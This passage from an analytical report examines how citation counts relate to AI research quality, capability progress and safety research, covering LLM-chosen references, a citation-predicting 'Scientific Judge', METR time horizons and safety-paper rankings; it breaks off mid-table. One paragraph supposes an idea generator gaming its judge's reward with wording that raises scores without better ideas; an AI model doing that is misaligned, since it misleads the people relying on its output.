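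More experiments linked the preference to the papers' content. GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when other models rewrote every title and abstract. When the team paired each abstract with a different invented author and year, the preference stayed with the abstract. The models may still have learned from their training data which kinds of work people cite. The study also covers only one topic and doesn't show which papers a model would find by itself.

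If authors let models choose references, the main loss would be independence. Suppose that none of the shared preference reflects merit. The average of *n* judges whose choices have a correlation of *r* is then worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. For eleven models and a correlation of 0.65, that is about one and a half. The case for counting citations rests on pooling the choices of many people, and choices that pass through a handful of similar models would pool much less information than their number suggests.

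### Citations made by AI systems

In some papers, no human now chooses the references. In 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts with results from its AI systems. *Cited by AGI*, an independent analysis by DePue, counted 16,576 references in 722 of these manuscripts as of October 6, 2026, and ranked the 9,399 human authors they cite. The reference count is about 7% of the total for all papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024.

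The site sorts the manuscripts into 372 families of results and can rank authors by citations, manuscripts or families. The choice of measure greatly changes how these five authors rank.

| Author | Citations | Manuscripts | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osamu Fujino | 120 | 37 | 12 |
| Elliott Lieb | 111 | 57 | 29 |
| Jean-Pierre Demailly | 107 | 46 | 23 |
| Paul Erdős | 78 | 52 | 40 |
| Ben Morris | 58 | 14 | 2 |

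Fujino leads by citations, Lieb by manuscripts and Erdős by families. Morris's 58 citations all come from two families.

There is a good argument for counting these citations like any others. A theorem that an AI system needs for a proof has influenced that proof, whoever wrote it. A mathematical reference may even be better evidence of influence than most, because the proof would have a gap without the cited result. A person's citation of a well-known paper in an introduction often shows much less.

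The argument against is mostly about the volume of citations. People have limited time to write papers, which roughly limits how many citations they can give. An AI system can write hundreds of manuscripts, and if several of them prove versions of one result, each repeats much the same reference list. The 722 manuscripts also don't represent 722 separate judgements about which mathematics matters, whereas papers by 722 research groups would. Anyone can abuse the ability to mass-produce manuscripts, as the invented fake-news expert's 380 citations show.

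Merton's theory holds that researchers cite fairly because they all want recognition. An AI system has no career to protect, so the theory gives no reason to expect its references to be fair, even though the mathematicians it cites still deserve the credit.

A reasonable compromise would be to count each family of results once and to report AI citations separately from human ones. Counting each family once is possible for OpenAI's release because DePue's table lets anyone trace each count back to its manuscript. Separating AI citations is harder because databases don't record who chose a reference, and a paper with human authors may contain a reference list that a model wrote.

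### Training a model to predict citations

Citation counts can also be used to train AI systems. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and a paper's impact as its expected citations summed over all future years.

The team took 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A language model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and predicted which paper had more citations. The team trained it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and called the result Scientific Judge.

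The test gave the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the better-cited paper both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and always picking the first paper scores 0%. These results are for the larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
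| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. It scored 87.5% on computer science papers, compared with 83.5% for the trained judge. The judge also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs with closely matched topics, so it had learned to do more than recognise famous laboratories and fashionable subjects.

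The team then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward for generating ideas. A second model read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared each idea with each of the others, and an idea's reward was the share of these comparisons it won:

*r*ᵢ = (comparisons that idea *i* wins) / (*G* − 1)

where *G* is the number of ideas in the group. After training on 4,000 papers, the 30-billion-parameter idea generator beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 test papers, according to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Against those three models' own ideas, it won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3%.

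A generator rewarded by an untrained judge won 73.0% of its comparisons with the original model, while the generator rewarded by a judge trained on citation data won 81.5%. Citation data therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points by which the second generator beat an even split. The other 23 points came from training a model on a judge's reward, even an untrained judge's. For follow-ups to papers published after the training period, the gap was larger, at 83.0% to 70.5%.

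### From predicting citations to having taste

By Tong and colleagues' definition, a model that predicts citations has part of scientific taste. Most people mean something else by taste, such as seeing that a neglected problem matters or that a popular method is a dead end. Whenever a community overlooked good work, the training pairs train the model to undervalue it too. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after years with few citations.

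The ICLR result is the best reason to think that the judge learned something more general, because reviewers score a paper before it has many citations. But review scores partly reflect reviewers' forecasts of a paper's influence, so the two targets overlap. Pairs with a clear winner are also easier to judge than the choices that require taste, which are usually between two good ideas. And the judge's input was only titles and abstracts, so it could not detect experimental flaws that don't appear in them.

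Generating ideas is a bigger step, and Goodhart's law applies to it directly. The judge's score for an idea is the idea's real promise plus an error, just as a citation count is *x* plus *y*. If promise and error vary equally and independently, then on average half of the top-scoring idea's lead over the average idea is error. Training repeats this selection thousands of times, and the generator learns whatever raises its score, including wording that doesn't improve the idea. The judge's accuracy on papers by human researchers doesn't show how accurate it is on ideas from a model trained to score well.

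The evaluation could not detect this, because three other language models scored the ideas and nobody carried any of them out. Alemohammad and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the three models' scores are independent, at least when the models read titles and abstracts.

A second attempt to measure taste has a more basic problem, because no human expert rated the papers for it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, asked ten models to score 300 papers in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The correct score for each paper is a weighted average of seven measures. Citations have the largest weight, 29.5%, and journal standing has 15.3%. The size and international spread of the author team account for another 10.1%, so adding a co-author from abroad can raise a paper's score. The weights come from how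 well each measure predicted citations and journal standing for 998 papers on quantum physics.

Models did poorly on it. Without tools, even the better ones were off by more than 30% of the correct score on average. Results usually improved when the models could use nine tools that look up data about a paper, and the best were then off by 20–30%. One of the tools returns the paper's citation count, so the improvement comes partly from seeing a piece of the answer. Correlations for novelty, conceptual innovation and disruptiveness, which are closer to what people mean by taste, were near zero with or without tools.

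The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differed. Tong and colleagues' judge had to predict which of two papers would collect more citations, while Gao and colleagues' models had to estimate an exact score that combined several measures. Both studies use bibliometric success as the target, so neither can distinguish taste from a good sense of what is popular. A test that separates the two would use pairs in which citations and careful expert judgement disagree, such as a heavily used dataset with faulty labels paired with a sound paper that hardly anybody has read. If a judge always picks the more cited paper in such pairs, it has learned what researchers cite rather than which work is better.

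## What citation rankings show about capability progress

Capability progress is improvement in what AI systems can do, measured by testing the systems. Citation counts are easier to check against capability progress than against quality or taste, because a program that a model wrote either passes its tests or fails them, whatever reviewers think of the paper describing the model.

People use rankings of the most-cited AI papers to judge which papers supplied the methods in today's systems, which organisations are ahead, and, from a rush of new citations, how quickly systems are improving. Rankings are a fairly good guide to the methods, a poor guide to who is ahead, and almost no guide to how quickly systems are improving.

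### Which methods built today's systems

The best evidence for the rankings is the way modern models are built. DeepSeek-R1, whose design is public, is a transformer with shortcut connections like those in ResNet. Its developers trained it with a variant of Adam, and people often use LoRA to adapt models of this kind. The papers that introduced the transformer, ResNet, Adam and LoRA have at least 14,000 citations each. Someone who had read only the most-cited methods papers of 2014 to 2021 would understand a good part of how the model works.

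Fame is one reason for this, but researchers also tend to drop a method that does badly on a shared test, so an architecture that people still cite and use after ten years has survived many attempts to beat it. The foundation-model study's adoption data fit this pattern, since computer science papers adopted a version of ResNet more than any other model.

A high place on *Nature*'s list shows that many people found a paper useful, but not necessarily for building more capable AI. Of the eight AI papers on the list, only ResNet and the transformer describe parts of a large language model. Random forests and Scikit-learn mostly serve scientists who analyse data, U-Net is for images, and AlexNet and ImageNet were earlier steps towards large language models.

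Rankings also leave out work that nobody wrote up. Much of the work on a large model consists of cleaning data, keeping thousands of chips running and choosing training settings. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from "fairly boring work" such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. A company that finds a better mix can keep it secret, leaving no paper to cite. Citation counts can also miss public methods. Muon, an optimiser that several developers of large open models have used instead of Adam, first appeared in a blog post, and OpenAlex may drop such sources from reference lists.

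Nobody outside the AI companies can say how much of recent progress depends on unpublished work, but the companies' caution suggests that it is a lot. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that Anthropic believes the information could help its rivals, but they might learn less from it than Anthropic fears.

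*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists other reasons why companies leave research unpublished. Foreign governments might use it, and some staff don't want to write papers. The report covers safety research, some of which also makes systems more capable. The commercial reason for not publishing must be stronger for research whose whole purpose is capability.

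Citation rankings can favor a lab that publishes its methods over one that developed a capability earlier. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 paper described a training method that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, and researchers cite that paper. The ranking is a fair record of influence, because other researchers could build on DeepSeek's published method but not on OpenAI's unpublished one, though it doesn't show which lab developed a reasoning model first.

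### Who leads now

Citation rankings include only published work, so a laboratory's total depends on how much it publishes as well as on the quality of its work. Suppose one laboratory produces twice as many useful results as another but publishes only a quarter of them, while the other publishes everything. If each published result attracts the same number of citations, the stronger laboratory gets half as many citations as the weaker one.

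DeepSeek-R1 benefits in citation counts because its paper describes the method and anyone can download the model. On one day in late November 2026, the paper gained 38 citations in ResearchBoard's count, more than any other recent paper. By then the model was almost two years old, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days earlier. The ten most-cited papers of the previous two years include no report on a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One of the ten is from Google, but it is about answering medical questions.

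Laboratories that don't publish their methods can still collect citations. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, architecture and training data, but researchers cite it, often just to identify the model they tested. Such citations are some evidence that OpenAI had a model worth testing, but not that anyone learned how to build one.

Epoch AI, whose list of models the foundation-model study used, has included a model in its database of notable models if the paper behind it had more than 1,000 citations. A model could also qualify by improving on the best known result on a recognised benchmark, by historical importance or by very wide use. The citation rule is sensible for older models, but a model released last month has to qualify in one of the other ways, since no paper that new has 1,000 citations.

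In 2023 Ben Cottier and two colleagues at Epoch AI also compared companies on publications, citations, the size of their training runs and their contributions to the algorithms behind language models. Google, OpenAI and Meta led on several citation measures. But newcomers such as Anthropic had by then matched or overtaken older companies in the size of their training runs, so the companies whose position was changing ranked differently depending on the measure.

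Delaney and colleagues used that comparison as one of several reasons for treating Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading developers. The others included the largest publicly known training runs and the best chatbots. They noted that Meta and Microsoft would also qualify on some of these criteria. That seems the right weight to give citations here. They can support a conclusion based mainly on the systems themselves, but they accumulate too slowly and depend too much on publishing habits to establish it alone.

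Epoch AI uses test results to judge how good models are now. It found that capability progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those subjects, which makes them easy to train on, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A fourth test, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule one out.

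### How fast systems improve

METR measures speed through time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The measurement has four steps:

1. Hire skilled people to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
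2. Run the AI agent on each task six times.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's human time.
4. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the third step can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty. It doesn't say how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

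METR (2026) reports that the best time horizon in its first dataset doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months by November 2026.

Citations move much more slowly. Even in computer vision, the fastest subfield, leading papers of the late 2010s took about 400 days to reach 100 citations. If *L* is that delay and *D* is the doubling time, horizons grow over the delay by a factor of

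2^(*L*/*D*)

A strong paper took 13.1 months (*L*) to reach 100 citations, and the length of tasks the best systems could handle doubled every 3.6 months (*D*). Task length therefore doubled about 3.6 times, or grew about twelvefold, between the paper's release and its 100th citation.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines an old citation delay with the current growth rate. Using the 7-month doubling time from the older period gives 3.7-fold growth. If authors now cite twice as fast as they did then, the current rate gives about 3.5-fold growth. Either way, systems more than triple their horizon during the delay, which makes it too long for tracking their speed of progress. Even with no delay, citations would not measure that speed, because a citation does not correspond to a fixed amount of capability. A hundred citations to a training method could follow a tiny improvement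 or a huge one.

METR's time horizons also have problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this means the early part of the trend looks too fast compared with the recent part.

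METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and estimated the rest.

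A more serious objection is that the trend may not carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate. Those estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. Agents did worse on messier tasks. The trend therefore describes one kind of task, and the twelvefold figure does not imply twelve times as much useful labour.

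OpenAI offers a measure that involves no tasks. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist published how well its models predict unseen text at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the calculation takes the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next one. The score averages this over all *N* pieces of text, called tokens:

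log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. Raising *e* to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability of the correct token, which is easier to picture.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
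| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published scores, leaving out the score for an internal OpenAI model. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

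Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure, and admits that publishing the scores helps competitors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in between, through reasoning and later stages of training, and the scores reflect almost none of that improvement. The scores may also be hard to compare across models, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

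Direct measures of capability disagree about whether 2026 was a turning point. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers found that two broad capability indices, ECI and MCI, show no break where OpenAI's perplexity scores do. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on an answer. More testing can settle the disagreement, since each measure describes the systems themselves. Citation data would not help, and the work behind the faster fall in OpenAI's scores may never appear in a citable paper.

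### Computing power and citations

Training leading AI models takes enormous computing power, and the amount used has grown much faster than the speed of individual chips. If citations closely followed capability, one might expect papers that used more hardware to receive many more citations. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, using 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at the language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL.

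They used a language model to extract the type and number of graphics chips (GPUs) each paper reports, after checking the method against 400 hand-labelled papers. They then multiplied the number of chips by the chip's theoretical top speed and kept the largest set-up in each paper. Only 5,360 papers gave enough detail for an exact figure, so the main comparisons use those.

| Papers from 2020 to 2023 in the top 20% by hardware each year | Share of total |
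|---|---|
| Reported computing capacity | 83.9–89.9% |
| Citations | 27–32% |
| Paper awards | 20–33% |

Using more hardware seems to help papers get cited a little. Among the top fifth of papers by hardware, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the others. Most highly cited papers came from outside that top fifth.

After the team also adjusted for differences such as year, conference and topic, a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a citation rank 3.52 percentile points higher. Hardware explained an additional 0.4% of the variation in citations. The effect was smaller and statistically uncertain when measured with OpenAlex's own normalised percentile. The number of chips predicted citations more consistently than having the newest kind.

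The study doesn't cover the frontier. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers with a chip count reported nine or more chips, and the largest training runs use many thousands. The measure also omits how long the chips ran. A team with one chip for six months could have used more computing than a team with eight for a week. These errors would weaken any real relationship, so the true effect is probably somewhat larger than the reported one.

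Citations in this literature seem to go to work that other researchers can use. A new test or an analysis of existing models may need little hardware, and others can use it at once. A model that needed a large cluster may score better but offer nothing that a reader with eight chips can copy. This would explain why open methods rank so high and why rankings show little about the scale on which the leading systems improve.

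### Progress or crowding

A surge of citations to one method could mean that the method works, or that many researchers have moved into the same area. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that a method's success tends to draw researchers into the same area. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 in OpenAlex.

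Their main measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. They calculated it for each year's citations, among papers that received at least one that year. It was about 0.60 before 2017, when the transformer was introduced, then rose to a peak of 0.69 and fell slightly. The coefficient would be 0.60 if 40% of the papers shared all the citations equally, and 0.69 if 31% did.

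Research topics narrowed too. The team picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and used a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers used them. The coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years, after decades with little change. Over the same period, AI grew from 40% of computer science papers to more than 55%. Researchers switched their main area between AI, systems and theory 918,862 times, and 53.8% of those switches were into AI.

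A paper's citations can rise simply because its field grows. Suppose one AI paper in ten cites the transformer paper and nobody outside AI does. If AI grows from 40% to 55% of a literature, the share of papers citing the transformer paper rises from 4% to 5.5%, a gain of more than a third, even though it is no more useful to each AI researcher than before.

Lu and colleagues go further and argue that crowding uses up the variety from which the next breakthrough must come. To test this, they treated each noun that appears regularly in abstracts as an idea, which they counted as new when it first caught on and as inactive after three years of disuse. New ideas became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and then declined. The number of active ideas followed a curve that levels off, and after each breakthrough it ended up below the predicted level, with a larger shortfall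 after the transformer than after AlexNet. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) objects that a noun is not an idea, since researchers can describe a new method in old words and a term can become fashionable without a new discovery. It adds that computing power, investment and commercial demand grew during the same years, so the transformer may not be the cause. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with phrases and with other ways of extracting nouns. These checks show that the pattern in the vocabulary is real, but they don't answer the objection that nouns are not ideas. Lu and colleagues also say that the period since large language models took off is too short for a firm conclusion.

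They show the original transformer paper's share of citations peaking and then falling, which they read as a sign that breakthroughs fade. But their data come from a December 2025 copy of OpenAlex, and that month users found that the database had lost most of the paper's citations, so the fall may be partly an error in the record. It could also come from authors who now consider the transformer too familiar to need a reference.

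Published AI research has narrowed since 2017 while capabilities have improved. Time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's faster gains in 2026 came after most of the narrowing. This does not refute Lu and colleagues, who worry about what will replace the current approach, not how far it can go. Their data also cover only published papers, and a company could be exploring many alternatives without publishing them.

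A closer look at the citing papers can sometimes distinguish these cases, though a surge in citations alone can't. If a growing share of the papers run or extend the method, and systems built on it keep improving on tests, the surge probably reflects progress. If most of the growth is in background mentions, crowding is more likely. These checks help little in finding the next method. Lu and colleagues conclude that neither citation data nor reviewers' verdicts reliably identify the research that will start the next cycle, and they point out that the neural networks behind today's systems were a minority interest for decades.

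## What citation rankings show about safety progress

Safety progress is improvement in how reliably AI systems avoid harm, or in people's ability to detect and prevent it. Citation counts are harder to check against safety progress than against capability progress because people can see whether a model solved a problem but can't count the accidents that safety work prevented. Researchers also disagree about which papers are safety research, so a list of the most-cited safety papers depends on how its compilers define the field.

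### What counts as safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, defines AI safety research broadly, as work on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with minimal adverse side effects. That includes robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, bias, alignment with human intentions, monitoring, and testing systems in use. ETO usually excludes research agendas, studies of safety research itself, and most work on privacy, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a well-known 2016 agenda, would probably not count. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, about 45,000 English-language safety articles were published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research.

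Other counts use a narrower definition and cover only leading conferences. In one of them, a language model classified all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards by title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 as safety work on advanced AI. Fairness and the reliability of ordinary models were separate categories. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure predates that year's NeurIPS.

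In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A language model screened every paper, then a newer version reread the 3,172 candidates and kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal. These papers' share of the total grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

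| Count | Papers covered | Definition | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | broad, including bias, robustness and explainability | about 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | ten conferences, 2025 | narrow, highly capable systems | 6.4% |
| Classification of leading conferences | ICLR and ICML, 2026 | narrow, advanced AI | 8.3% |

The broadest definition gives the smallest share because the counts cover different years and different papers. Between 2019 and 2023, 215 of the 22,661 papers at the three conferences, just under 1%, were safety papers under the narrow classification. Most of the growth came later. ETO's total also includes a great deal of applied work. About 10% of AI articles in English concern medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

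The two narrow counts agree closely for 2025, at 6.1% and 6.4%, but they are not independent because both used DeepSeek models, similar definitions, and only titles and abstracts.

Changing the definition of safety has a much larger effect. Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who counted robustness and uncertainty as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

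The definition of safety also affects which harms are counted. Only 8 of the study's 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that a field with this gap cannot claim to protect everyone. They acknowledge that the result follows partly from the definition, which usually assigns social bias in language models to ethics. But the papers' wording shows the same division, since only 3 of 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in the language of safety. A paper that makes a hiring system less biased therefore counts as safety research for ETO but as ethics research for Silva and Oduro, so it could top one ranking of safety papers and be missing from the other.

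### Why safety articles have more citations than average

ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A year earlier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported averages of 33 and 16. The gap may mean that safety research is unusually influential, but it can also arise from where the papers appear.

Suppose papers in well-known venues average 46 citations and papers elsewhere average 10, whatever their subject. Suppose also that half of safety papers appear in well-known venues, but only a sixth of all AI papers do.

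| | Share in well-known venues | Calculation | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 1/2 | (1/2 × 46) + (1/2 × 10) | 28 |
| All AI papers | 1/6 | (1/6 × 46) + (5/6 × 10) | 16 |

The means match ETO's exactly, although safety papers have no advantage within any venue.

The example requires safety papers to make up about 6% of papers in well-known venues, three times their share of AI research generally. Silva and Oduro's data make this plausible, since safety and ethics together account for 9.2% of papers at the ten conferences, or about 8% without privacy papers, which ETO mostly excludes. The check is rough because the years differ and three of the ten conferences specialise in ethics.

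A venue effect would mean that readers cannot treat the 12-citation gap as a measure of how much researchers value safety papers compared with other papers of the same standing. It would not show that safety papers are ordinary, because selective conferences may accept more of them for their quality or because the subject is fashionable.

The rapid growth of safety research also affects its average citation count. ETO estimates that annual output rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large jump in 2023. New articles have had little time to collect citations, which may explain why the average fell from 33 to 28 when the period moved forward by a year. But growth also tends to bring older safety articles more citations, as in any expanding subfield, so it both raises and lowers ETO's averages.

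Classification errors also matter. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop the classifier. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the staff on 75%. In a test against the staff's labels, the classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it flagged were safety articles.

If those rates held across the whole database, about 12,100 of the 45,000 articles would not be safety research, and the classifier would have missed about 8,300 that are. These errors nearly cancel in the total, which would be about 41,000, but a single misclassified famous paper can still take first place in a ranking. The real error rate is probably higher, because the labelled articles came from a pool with a larger share of safety work than AI research as a whole.

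Mislabelled articles probably don't cause the citation gap. If the mislabelled articles averaged 16 citations, like other AI articles, the genuine safety articles would average about 32. But some of the rules used to train the classifier rely on an article's venue or publication year. If the classifier is more likely to identify safety work at well-known AI conferences, it will exaggerate how concentrated safety research is there.

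### Averages by country and organisation

ETO's newest figures cover 2019 to 2024. They also list the most-cited tenth of each year's safety articles separately, so readers can calculate the average for the rest.

| Country | Articles | Citations per article | Articles in the most-cited tenth | Citations per article without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 17.9 |
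| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 14.2 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 264 | 14.7 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 313 | 15.9 |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 230 | 17.6 |

Highly cited articles make up 14% of American articles but receive 68% of the country's citations. Without them, the American lead over China shrinks from nearly 13 citations per article to fewer than 4. The last column describes the typical article much better, but it isn't a fairer ranking because it leaves out each country's most cited work. India's average is low because its output grew by 1,481% over the period, so most of its articles are new and have had less time to be cited.

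The country figures also depend on how ETO processes its data. The American share of safety articles was 40% for 2017–2022, 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024. The first figure implies about 12,000 American articles, more than the 11,829 in the latest period, even though ETO says American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Most of the fall must therefore come from changes in the data, and ETO's improved records of authors' affiliations are a likely cause.

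Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles of any organisation, with 646 and an average of 90.3 citations. Google has 363 articles with an average of 199.5 citations, and 119 highly cited articles account for about 89% of its total citations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most safety articles. Baidu is tenth, with 76.

### Companies and universities

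OpenAI and Anthropic rank much higher by total citations. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, including work on systems already in use.

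They divided each paper's citations among institutions by their share of its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and the paper has 1,000 citations, OpenAI gets 500 citations and half a paper. Without this adjustment, a company could claim full credit for a paper that only one of its employees worked on. The table shows some of the adjusted figures for all generative AI research.

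| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

For safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Most of the companies' advantage came from papers on alignment and on testing models before release.

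The adjustment assumes that all authors contributed equally. If a university student designs and runs an experiment while three OpenAI researchers provide advice and computing power, OpenAI gets three-quarters of the credit. A company can also get too little credit when one of its researchers leads a large university team. Strauss and colleagues also gave each author a single affiliation, choosing one of the eleven institutions when an author listed several.

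Dividing the credit does not correct for differences in how the team collected the papers. OpenAlex, their main source, had no papers from Anthropic, so they gathered those from Anthropic's website. They added OpenAI's papers in the same way, partly from a dataset by Delaney and colleagues. They found university papers through a keyword search of OpenAlex. A company chooses what to feature on its website, which probably raises its average. The team also filled in missing citation counts from several other sources, and databases can give very different counts for the same paper.

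One error instead understates a company's total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by about 73%. Many errors like these would not erase the companies' lead in safety citations, but they could change how the companies rank against each other.

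A lead in citations doesn't mean the companies studied the most pressing problems. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk uses and failures, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They blame commercial incentives and a focus on catastrophic risk. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts will have missed some relevant papers, though probably not enough to change the conclusion.

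### Safety work outside the indexes

Much safety research never becomes a conference paper or journal article. Researchers publish it in Alignment Forum and LessWrong posts, nonprofit reports, and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's risks and test results. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, and Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports.

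Safety research posted on forums usually has no record in citation databases, so they count neither the citations a post receives nor the ones it makes. If three companies' system cards and forty forum posts relied on the same report, its citation count could still be zero in a database that covers only papers.

The missing work is not a random sample, because some topics hardly appear at conferences at all.

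| Topic | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Three leading conferences, 2019–2026 |
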